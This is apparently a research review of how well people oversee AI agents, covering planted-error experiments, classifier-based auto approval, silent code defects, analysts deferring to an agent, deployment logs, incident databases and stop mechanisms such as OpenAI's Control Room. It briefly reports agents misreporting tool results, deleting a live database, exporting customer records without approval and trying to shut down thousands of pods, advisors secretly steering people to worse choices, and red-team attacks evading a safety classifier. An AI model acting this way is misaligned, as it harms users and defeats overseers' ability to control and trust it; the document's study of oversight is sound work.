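Mitchell and colleagues want the companies that build agents, and the organisations that use them, to support overseers instead of just telling them to be careful. They list more than twenty remedies, most of them from other fields, but don't test them on people overseeing agents.

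One option is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of threats into X-ray pictures. A reviewer who misses too many would get a break, a different task or more training. Planted errors should also keep reviewers looking, because people search less thoroughly when they rarely find anything.

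An organisation would need quite a lot of planted errors to judge one person. Suppose it tests each reviewer with ten and retrains those who catch five or fewer. This would pick out 62 percent of reviewers whose detection rate had fallen to 50 percent, along with 3 percent of those who still catch 80 percent. If only one request in 50 contains a planted error, each reviewer has to get through about 500 requests to complete the test, and their attention could lapse long before then.

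In batch review, the agent completes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together. This makes it easier to see how the changes are related, and it interrupts people less. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 respondents preferred to check in at key milestones. But the agent must work where changes are easy to discard, such as in a separate copy of the files, or the review will come too late.

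Enforced breaks are meant to limit fatigue, while rotation moves people between tasks or between working with and without AI. Rotation has some experimental support, because people in the study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy monitored better after a short return to manual work. Unlike a break, working without AI may also preserve skill.

Finally, the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from its approval. An independent reviewer has one less reason to say yes, but has to find out what the user wanted. Users already know this, which is their main advantage as overseers. Independent review would suit a bank better than a person using an agent at home.

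Mitchell and colleagues point out that planted errors, breaks and separate roles don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the time, so they keep working when that judgement declines. They acknowledge drawbacks to some of their other proposals. Tracking how long people spend on each review, for example, is workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge employees' performance.

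### Will people adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem, because tired people don't read explanations closely either, and no display can fix bad incentives or shifts that are too long.

Others say that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems are reliably aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on the preferences of worn-out reviewers could make systems worse. Handing the reviewing to other AI systems doesn't entirely remove the need for people. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities, says that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the resulting system.

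The most serious objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people evaluate a search engine's results, but have to authorise an agent's actions while following a plan of many steps. They also say that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up, and cite research in which improving models' reasoning made them more likely to invent tools or misreport what tools had done.

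These replies show that adapting to agents is harder than adapting to search engines, but there are already signs that people are doing it. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers put more effort into planning so that they have less to supervise later. They tell the agent what not to do as well as what to do, and sometimes have several agents draft plans, because disagreements between the drafts expose weak assumptions.

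People adapt to the mistakes they find out about. A user notices at once when a search result leads to a useless page, but one who approves 500 requests without reading them, and sees nothing go wrong, learns that reading them is a waste of time. If one of those requests introduced a fault that surfaces six months later, the user may never connect the two. Planted errors could correct this if somebody tells the user about each one they missed.

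## Experiments with people overseeing AI agents

In 2026 Anthropic planted one fake danger in each of 1,053 people's work sessions to measure how well they reviewed an agent's actions. Two smaller experiments from the same year tested whether programmers notice faults in an agent's code, and whether analysts make their own decisions when their agent favors one option. The three experiments are relevant to the predictions about fatigue, silent faults, confidence and skill. None compared approving whole plans with approving single actions, or gave people a few seconds to veto an action.

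### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired its testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic then compared them with auto mode, in which a program called a classifier, rather than the user, judges whether each action is safe or risky. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

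The share of dangerous commands that people blocked also fell, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The older research predicts this decline. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had reported placing the dangerous prompts at random.

However, fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure. If all the testers had kept to the early rate of 17 percent, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, stopping only 36 of the 910 they missed. Turan's capacity model assumed that even an exhausted reviewer catches 20 percent of dangerous actions, but these testers caught less than that even when they were fresh.

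Something else must have made them approve so readily. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose, and some may have guessed, correctly, that the environment was disposable. Others may have read the command without understanding it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, which affect how far the result applies to ordinary work. Developers have much more reason to read a command that would wipe their own laptop. But Anthropic's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in real use, which doesn't suggest that they study each one.

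### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

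If either the human reviewer or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have blocked 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6 percent. That is 800 more than the reviewer alone and 6 more than the classifier alone. Adding the reviewer to the classifier also requires somebody to answer every prompt.

People were also worse at catching the commands that the classifier missed. They blocked 5 percent of these (6 of 116), compared with 15 percent of the commands it caught. If they had been equally good at both, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116. Perhaps the commands that a classifier misses also look harmless to people. Some of the 116 may have been defensible in context, in which case it was right to let them through. Either way, an engineer who treats a person and a classifier as independent checks will overestimate how much they catch together.

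People may still be useful alongside a classifier. The testers had to answer prompts throughout, and someone who sees only a few doubtful cases a day might read them properly. After auto mode has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. The user's attention is more useful than usual in those sessions, because the agent is proposing the most dangerous actions or the classifier is making the most mistakes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense only if people read such requests much more carefully than the testers read theirs, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

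A bigger gap in the comparison is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier or the testers blocked safe commands in this test. Without those rates, neither can be judged fairly, because a classifier or tester that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. A classifier that wrongly blocks one safe action in a hundred is a minor nuisance, but many users would turn it off if it blocked one in five.

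Anthropic sells the product and published these results while announcing that auto mode would become the default for most of its customers, which is a reason to want an independent replication. But the human result of 13.6 percent doesn't depend on how good the classifier is, and with more than a thousand testers, its sampling error is small.

### Faults that pass the checks

Faulty code can be harder to spot than a dangerous command because it can look just like correct code. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice it.

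The researchers had 36 people who knew Python each use a coding agent to write six short functions, for jobs such as adding up members' bills. They controlled the agent's output so that each participant got two correct solutions, two with a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and two with a "silent defect" that the checks did not catch. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could move on once the checks passed and they were satisfied, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

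Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent, but readily identified the faults that made checks fail. This agrees with the prediction that people catch faults that raise an alarm and miss those that don't. However, the comparison made the faults that failed checks easier to catch, because a comment beside each failed check explained the problem and nobody could finish the task without getting the check to pass.

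The 39 percent figure also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. In the billing task, the agent ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 people fixed the error. In a timetable task, it merged back-to-back classes that should have stayed separate. Only 1 of 12 people fixed that error, even though people spent longer on the task, an average of 8.7 minutes compared with 6.1 for billing. Another set of six tasks could easily have given a figure of 20 or 60 percent.

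People's confidence was almost no guide to whether they had resolved the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks (79 percent) where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first half of the study, average confidence was 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for missed ones. In the second half, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. These results fit the prediction that confident reviewers miss nearly as many faults as doubtful ones.

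Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking nearly one point higher, on a five-point scale, for the defect they resolved. But participants who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not spend more time or run more tests than the others. A manager could therefore learn something when a reviewer reports being less careful than usual, but not by comparing one reviewer's rating with another's.

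### Checking the wrong thing

Few of the 43 misses came from people who did nothing. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what each participant did before handing over the faulty code, and their counts cover every miss.

| What the participant did | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
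| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

To expose the billing fault, somebody had to enter a charge and an equal refund for the same member and check whether the total came to zero. Neither rerunning the task's example nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal it. One participant noticed that the example for another task never tested whether the code treated capital and small letters alike, ran that test and found that the code failed. Others asked the agent to check its own code, or pasted in the instructions and told it to handle unusual cases.

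This differs from the lapses of attention in the older experiments. Parasuraman's participants neglected the automated task because they were busy with two others, while these programmers had only one task and mostly examined it. Telling them to check more would probably have increased the number of general checks. Showing them which requirements no test has covered yet might help more. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest this but haven't tried it.

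People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went to repairing the defect and testing the repair, so the difference doesn't show that more time would have helped people find the defects they missed. People also spent 62 percent of their time not typing on the successful tasks, compared with 43 percent on the others. They may have been reading the code or thinking about it, so counting keystrokes would be a misleading way to measure oversight.

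Participants who rated their programming skill higher resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits the prediction about skill, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Nobody was assigned to practise programming or working with agents, so the advanced group may differ from the beginners in more than skill.

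### What brings attention back

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between. The obvious interpretation is that a failure makes people suspicious and a single success reassures them.

However, people resolved about 39 percent of silent defects when the defect came before the visible failure. If suspicion had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to roughly that level, but it fell to 9 percent. A success after a failure might be unusually reassuring because people think the agent has recovered. The low rate could also be because the 11 tasks came from only six people, who may have been weaker programmers or had harder defects. Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty and still found a difference, but they call the result suggestive because the group was so small.

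Feedback had a more encouraging effect. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They made their own checks about as often as before, in just over 90 percent of tasks, but the share of tasks in which they recognised the defect rose from 31 to 54 percent. One participant, who had thought all three solutions were good, began to suspect traps in the questions after learning that one had failed.

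This result gives some support for planting errors in an agent's work and telling people which ones they missed. But everyone got the feedback, so the improvement could also have come from the extra practice they had by the second half. People got better at finding defects, but their confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so they didn't get better at knowing when they had missed one.

Even the improved rate may overstate how well people supervise agents at work. The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, and people who find errors that often have good reason to keep checking. In Wolfe's experiment, people searching pictures missed far more targets when targets were rare. On the other hand, at least one participant in the agent study admitted to checking less because the tasks felt unimportant, and a professional whose code will handle real money might check more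 carefully.

### Analysts and a coin toss

Defective code can be checked against a right answer, but much expert work consists of choices that have none. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) says the usual assumption is that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. The research paper it summarises, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), tested this in a randomized trial with 50 analysts who specialise in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out cause and effect.

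Each analyst used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service for an imaginary farming cooperative, and then recommended whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it. The cooperative's board wanted to see productivity rise by about 3 to 4 percent but hadn't defined productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the choices that the analysts faced along the way:

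| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for the money spent on running the farm |
| Method of comparison | Compare how farms changed over time | Compare farms' levels, with statistical adjustments |
| Farms to assess | Those enrolled in the service | The whole membership |
| Weighting | Count each farm equally | Count farms by how much they produce |

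A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its assigned side, not to falsify data, and to change position if the data clearly contradicted it.

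The analysts chose the agent's side 86 percent of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have done so about half the time, because a coin flip determined which side it took. The result is the same as if the agent alone had decided 72 percent of the cases and the analysts had sided with it on half of the rest.

In 77 percent of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives at any point. When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a position, 60 percent of them switched, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

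The coin toss had a less certain effect on the final recommendation. The agent's assigned preference there shifted the analysts' choices by 17 percentage points, but Herdağdelen and colleagues could not rule out chance (p = 0.069). However, the earlier choices had already shaped much of the recommendation. The agent's four assigned preferences predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61 percent of the time. This analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance, but the result is believable because each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, as much as the board's whole threshold, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). An organisation that has a person approve only the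 final recommendation therefore leaves much of the decision to whatever influenced the analysis.

### Why following the agent was not a mistake

The 86 percent figure measures deference rather than error, because an analyst who followed the agent on all four choices would still have made four defensible choices. In the missile experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, the researchers knew which recommendations were wrong and could count the students who were misled. Nobody in this trial was misled in that sense. An analyst with no strong view on how to weight farms may reasonably accept a sensible argument from the agent, as they might from a colleague, and the trial doesn't show that they would have accepted a bad one.

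The analysts who used the agent seem to have made fewer mistakes. Another 11 people chose to do the task without it, and IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in method or code in 55 percent of their analyses, compared with 6 percent of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. Because the 11 were not randomly assigned, they may have been weaker analysts to begin with, and 55 percent of 11 is only six people. Still, the difference is too large to conclude with confidence that the 50 who used the agent would have done better on their own.

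When people defer to the same agent, their judgments are no longer independent. KIberblick reports that without any assigned preference, the agent made the same five choices in 91 percent of runs. Suppose a board asks three analysts for separate opinions on a question that divides the profession evenly. If they decide independently, all three will agree a quarter of the time. If each follows the same agent's preference 86 percent of the time, they will all agree 64 percent of the time, and the board may mistake this for strong evidence. A reviewer who looks for errors won't find the problem, because each analysis is sound.

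Asking the analysts wouldn't reveal it either. They usually recalled their choices correctly, and just over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. They needn't have been deceiving themselves, since people who find an argument convincing can honestly give it as their reason without saying where they heard it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Researchers could tell which by asking for the best case for the other option, which someone who had weighed both should be able to give.

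This agent was told to take a side and seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, so a real agent may have less influence. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis, and they all did the same task with invented data. The researchers also registered their plan only after 17 people had started. None of this is likely to explain a gap as large as the one between 50 and 86 percent, but the gap could be much smaller for specialists working on a question they know well.

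People can also be misled by an AI system designed to steer them towards worse choices. Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people AI advisors for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a friend, and secretly instructed some of the advisors to promote an inferior option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that those advisors shifted preferences towards the inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. At least three-quarters of the people they misled still called them helpful. The experiment does measure error, but the advisors only gave advice and took no actions themselves, and the participants were not experts judging work in their own field.

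### When people catch what agents miss

Some people oversee agents well but get less done. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, so they finished less of the test. The participants had to think aloud as they worked, which may have made all of them more careful than usual.

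Longer projects give people other chances to help. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three X-ray experiments in which a human worked with a team of AI agents, and reports who introduced, caught and fixed each error. The human caught 18 percent of the corrected errors in the first and third experiments, about as many as the lead agent caught in other members' work, and 8 percent in the second. The human hardly ever fixed the errors, and also introduced some, mostly slips and inaccurate estimates.

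The agents tended to diagnose problems from code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. That may be why this person added more than the testers did. A tester at a permission prompt reads the same command as the classifier and has no particular advantage over it, but a scientist who knows what the measurements should look like can notice problems that don't appear in a log. However, the X-ray experiments had no comparison group, and the percentages leave out any errors that the human and the agents all missed.

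## Records from deployed AI agents

Companies that run AI agents keep logs of ordinary work, where nobody has planted a fault or hired the users to take part. The logs cover far more people than the experiments do. But they record what users clicked but not what they noticed, so a single figure often has both a reassuring and a worrying explanation.

### Approved prompts and rejected plans

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes these figures as a sign that many people approve permission prompts by reflex but examine plans more closely.

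The figures don't establish either reading, though both are plausible. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will also approve 97 percent, and an agent that mostly reads files and runs tests could easily produce that mix. The experiment with 1,053 testers is stronger evidence of careless approval, because the researchers knew that every planted command was dangerous.

Users might reject more plans simply because more plans are wrong. A plan combines many choices, and a user who dislikes one of them may send back the whole thing. Suppose a plan has 16 steps and the user objects to each with a probability of 3 percent, the rate at which users reject single prompts. The chance of at least one objection is

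1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 0.39

A user who objects to 3 percent of prompts, and to each step of a sixteen-step plan at the same rate, would reject 39 percent of such plans while examining each step no more carefully than a prompt. Sixteen steps is an invented figure, and real objections aren't independent of each other, but the gap between 3 and 39 percent can arise without any difference in attention. People also reject plans for reasons other than mistakes, such as preferring another design or thinking of a new requirement.

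Researchers could settle the matter by planting the same fault in a plan that some users review and in a single command that others review. This would also test the prediction that people prevent more harm by approving whole plans.

The 97 percent approval rate also covers only the prompts that users still see. As of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any code. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off. People who find prompts tedious are therefore underrepresented among those who answer them, and the approval rate can't measure how carefully those people would have read the prompts.

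### From approving to interrupting

Users who stop approving an agent's actions may still supervise it by interrupting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

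In the policy sense, these users have moved from in the loop to on the loop. Anthropic sees the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring.

Some of the increase would probably occur even if users paid no more attention than before. A user asked to approve each action can reject a bad one, but without prompts the only way to object is to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

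The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised the agent differently from the start, and the comparison can't separate that difference from the effect of experience.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 of them. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and in 7 percent the user had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent or give it missing information in about 3 percent of turns. A turn can contain many actions, so they may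 object to a smaller share of actions than people who answer prompts do.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to intervene. The longest turns are hard to supervise because they require sustained attention. The 99.9th percentile turn length rose from less than 25 minutes in late September to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. Mackworth's observers, whose only task was to watch for signals, missed more of them after half an hour.

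Users probably seldom watch all of a long turn. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, most of the 17 experienced developers interviewed in July and August 2025 rarely followed an agent's work as it happened. Some noticed problems through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, which is consistent with Anthropic's logs of users interrupting slow agents. Developers also found it hard to steer an agent back on course. One preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

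Developers can start again, which a pilot or driver can seldom do. This makes it easier to recover from an agent's mistake than from the failures in the older experiments, provided the agent has changed only the files it was working on. The developers also gave agents small tasks, so there was often little to watch. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. The interviews are more than a year old, so the developers' habits may not suit agents that run for hours.

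Claude Code also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In about a third of all stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. These questions bring the user back into the loop without requiring constant monitoring, but only for problems that the agent detects. An agent that misunderstands the task without detecting the error will keep working, much as a car that misreads the lane markings issues no take-over request.

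Outside Claude Code, people were less involved in complex work than in simple work. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that other companies had built on its models. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87 percent of calls for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified a human where there was none. But some companies may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

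### Manual and automatic approval in real sessions

Anthropic has also compared harm in manually approved sessions with harm in auto mode, where a classifier judges each action. The company used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, from customers who had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it.

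In 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions, the agent did something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. "Seriously harmful" here means at least 7 on the ten-point scale, the level of deleting rows from a live database. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

But these are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the monitoring flagged sessions in each mode. If 100,000 sessions ran in each mode and the monitoring flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged automatic ones would contain serious harm. Auto mode would then look much safer by share of flagged sessions while causing slightly more harm overall. The ranking reverses if the monitoring flags automatic sessions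 more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

Users also chose their own mode. Someone about to change a live database might turn on manual approval because the work is dangerous, and new users might leave it on because it was the default. Either group could have more accidents for reasons unrelated to how they answered prompts. The comparison could also be biased in favour of manual approval, because auto mode allows longer sessions, which give an agent more opportunities to do harm.

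A better comparison is possible because on 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans but left Enterprise customers on the old default for the time being. If the company graded a random sample of all sessions from before and after that date, it could check whether serious harm fell more among the customers whose default had changed. Some customers had already picked a mode, but for the rest the company would have decided when the change happened.

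A full comparison also has to count safe actions that the classifier blocks. At Gusto, a business customer, about 10 percent of sessions included at least one blocked action, but this figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were safe.

### More output than anyone can read

Anthropic's employees run so many agents that they can't examine everything the agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even employees who did nothing but supervise would have only ten minutes for each hour of agent work.

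Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, nevertheless reports that Claude sessions spent 80 percent of their elapsed time waiting for a person. At that rate, an average of only one agent is working across five open sessions. The ten agents in the earlier queueing example waited a little over 40 percent of the time. Overload doesn't cause all of the waiting at Anthropic, since an agent also waits while its user is in a meeting.

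*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses the study's estimates of how long it would take an employee to read a week of their own agents' output at an assumed 250 words a minute.

| Department | Reading time for one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
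| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

The last row comes to more than six million words a week. An engineer would get through 9 percent of them in 40 hours of reading and less than 2 percent in one working day.

An engineer doesn't need to read every word, because some of the output is likely to be notes and drafts that the agent later replaces. But checking code usually takes longer than reading the same number of words of prose. Supervising this much work therefore depends on choosing the right 2 percent to read. If the engineer uses the agent's own summary to choose, they may never see a fault that the summary leaves out.

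Employees also have trouble telling which requests matter. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compares agents to children, some of whom want a juice box opened as urgently as another wants help with a bleeding finger. A supervisor who answers such requests in order will keep serious ones waiting behind trivial ones. In response, some employees use an agent to sort the other agents' requests. This could shorten the wait for important decisions, but it has the same weakness as the guard in Turan's model, because a person may never properly examine a request that the agent wrongly ranks as trivial.

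According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10 to 22 percent. Over the same period, the company hired fewer beginners, and the junior share of its technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent. Hochstein points out that if the whole industry does this, it will eventually run out of senior engineers, much as Bainbridge feared for plant operators. A hiring figure from one company doesn't show that anybody has lost skill, but it does mean fewer people are learning the work before they supervise it.

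Anthropic is an extreme case, since its employees build the product and feel pressure to use it for everything. But people outside the company also use it heavily. In a separate analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic puts average use at 20 hours a week, so many users may depend on agents for a large part of their work.

The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* coped with the volume by matching their effort to the stakes. One who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line. Others let agents run freely on prototypes that nobody would depend on. This is a sensible way to ration attention as long as the prototypes aren't later turned into products.

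When developers asked an agent for a fix, they often felt they had to review the whole change again, because the agent might have altered something else. A change that needs two corrections can therefore take three full reviews. Many developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although the experiment with silent defects shows how much such tests can miss. One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and trusted the result more when they agreed. This check is useful if the agents make different mistakes, but agents trained on similar material may well make some of the same ones.

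### Incidents with no time to intervene

Serious accidents are too rare to show up clearly in most usage figures, so researchers also study public incident databases. Of the 695 cases Wang and colleagues collected, 54 high-autonomy incidents and 6 low-autonomy ones gave nobody time to intervene.

That is 22 percent of the 242 high-autonomy incidents, compared with about 1 percent of the 453 low-autonomy ones. The difference is partly due to how low autonomy was defined. Wang and colleagues counted an incident as low-autonomy if the user was involved in each of the system's contributions, and a person involved at every step usually has a chance to object.

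PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so faster human reactions would have helped little. The agent was working on a routine task in a test environment and used an access token that was meant for managing internet domains but could also delete live data. Limiting the token to its stated purpose would have prevented the loss without anyone having to notice what the agent was doing. At a financial firm, an agent exported 45,000 customer records with no approval step, and the log entry appeared only after the data had left. Management by consent could have helped there if the person approving the export had understood the request.

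In the inbox deletion, by contrast, the stop order failed. The inbox's owner directed AI alignment work at Meta, so she presumably understood agents better than most users do. Staff at an Australian telecommunications company had similar trouble stopping a program that was sending technicians to jobs by mistake. It kept running while they tried to stop it, and stopping it could not recall the technicians who had already set out.

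Wang and colleagues count 152 incidents in which nobody noticed an error until it had affected later actions or other people, two and a half times as many as the incidents that left no time to intervene. Three-quarters of the 152 happened at low autonomy, where a person was involved throughout, so human involvement doesn't guarantee that someone will notice a mistake.

A reader with the right knowledge can still catch errors that others have missed. The consulting firm Deloitte gave an Australian government department a report that contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm identified the errors only after the report was published, and the same review before publication would have kept them out.

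Researchers can't calculate failure rates from these counts because the databases don't record the tasks that agents completed without trouble. The databases also can't include errors that nobody has discovered yet, so the count of 152 undetected failures is probably too low.

The collection is also broader than its title suggests. Many of the low-autonomy cases involve chatbots and voice assistants, which have little in common with an agent that edits a company's files. It is also probably missing about 230 relevant incidents, an estimate based on the 23 that Wang and colleagues found when they checked 280 of the 2,775 database records their searches had left out.

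Usage logs can supply part of the missing denominator. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most were presumably correct, but supervisors would have had to veto or refuse to approve the mistaken ones before the agent acted. Claude judged reversibility from the context of individual calls, so the figure is approximate.

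### Halting a job within 35 seconds

People in the incident collection who regained control of an agent generally did so by a different route from the one they used to give it instructions. The inbox owner needed her computer, and in another case police entered a flat and unplugged a voice assistant that had been playing loud music at two in the morning.

OpenAI has built a separate route of this kind, called Control Room, for its research computers. It is connected to every research job that produces model output, including training and evaluation runs, and works alongside the company's monitoring for misaligned behaviour. An order to stop doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, which should prevent the problem the inbox owner had.

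OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards for research, internal use and release to customers. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), models train without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For other problems, a research job stops only if ordered to, and the halt takes no more than 35 seconds.

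The automatic stop resembles the 2010 pause in futures trading, while an ordered halt has to wait for a decision. Suppose the monitoring takes one minute to raise an alert and an engineer takes five minutes to understand it and decide. Carrying out the halt then accounts for 9 percent of the total delay, so cutting that step to five seconds would save little. At Knight Capital, too, most of the delay came from looking for the fault.

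The 35-second figure applies only to OpenAI's research infrastructure. Customers who run agents on their own computers depend on whatever stop control those agents have. Halting a model's output prevents new commands but may not cancel one already running, so a deletion could continue after the model stops.

An action that takes seconds has to be checked before it runs. In a long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which Anthropic's computers run software, and to delete machines that were training models. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. This is management by consent with a program as the supervisor, so no person had to react in time. When the safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to expose the classifier's weaknesses, it missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened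 it.
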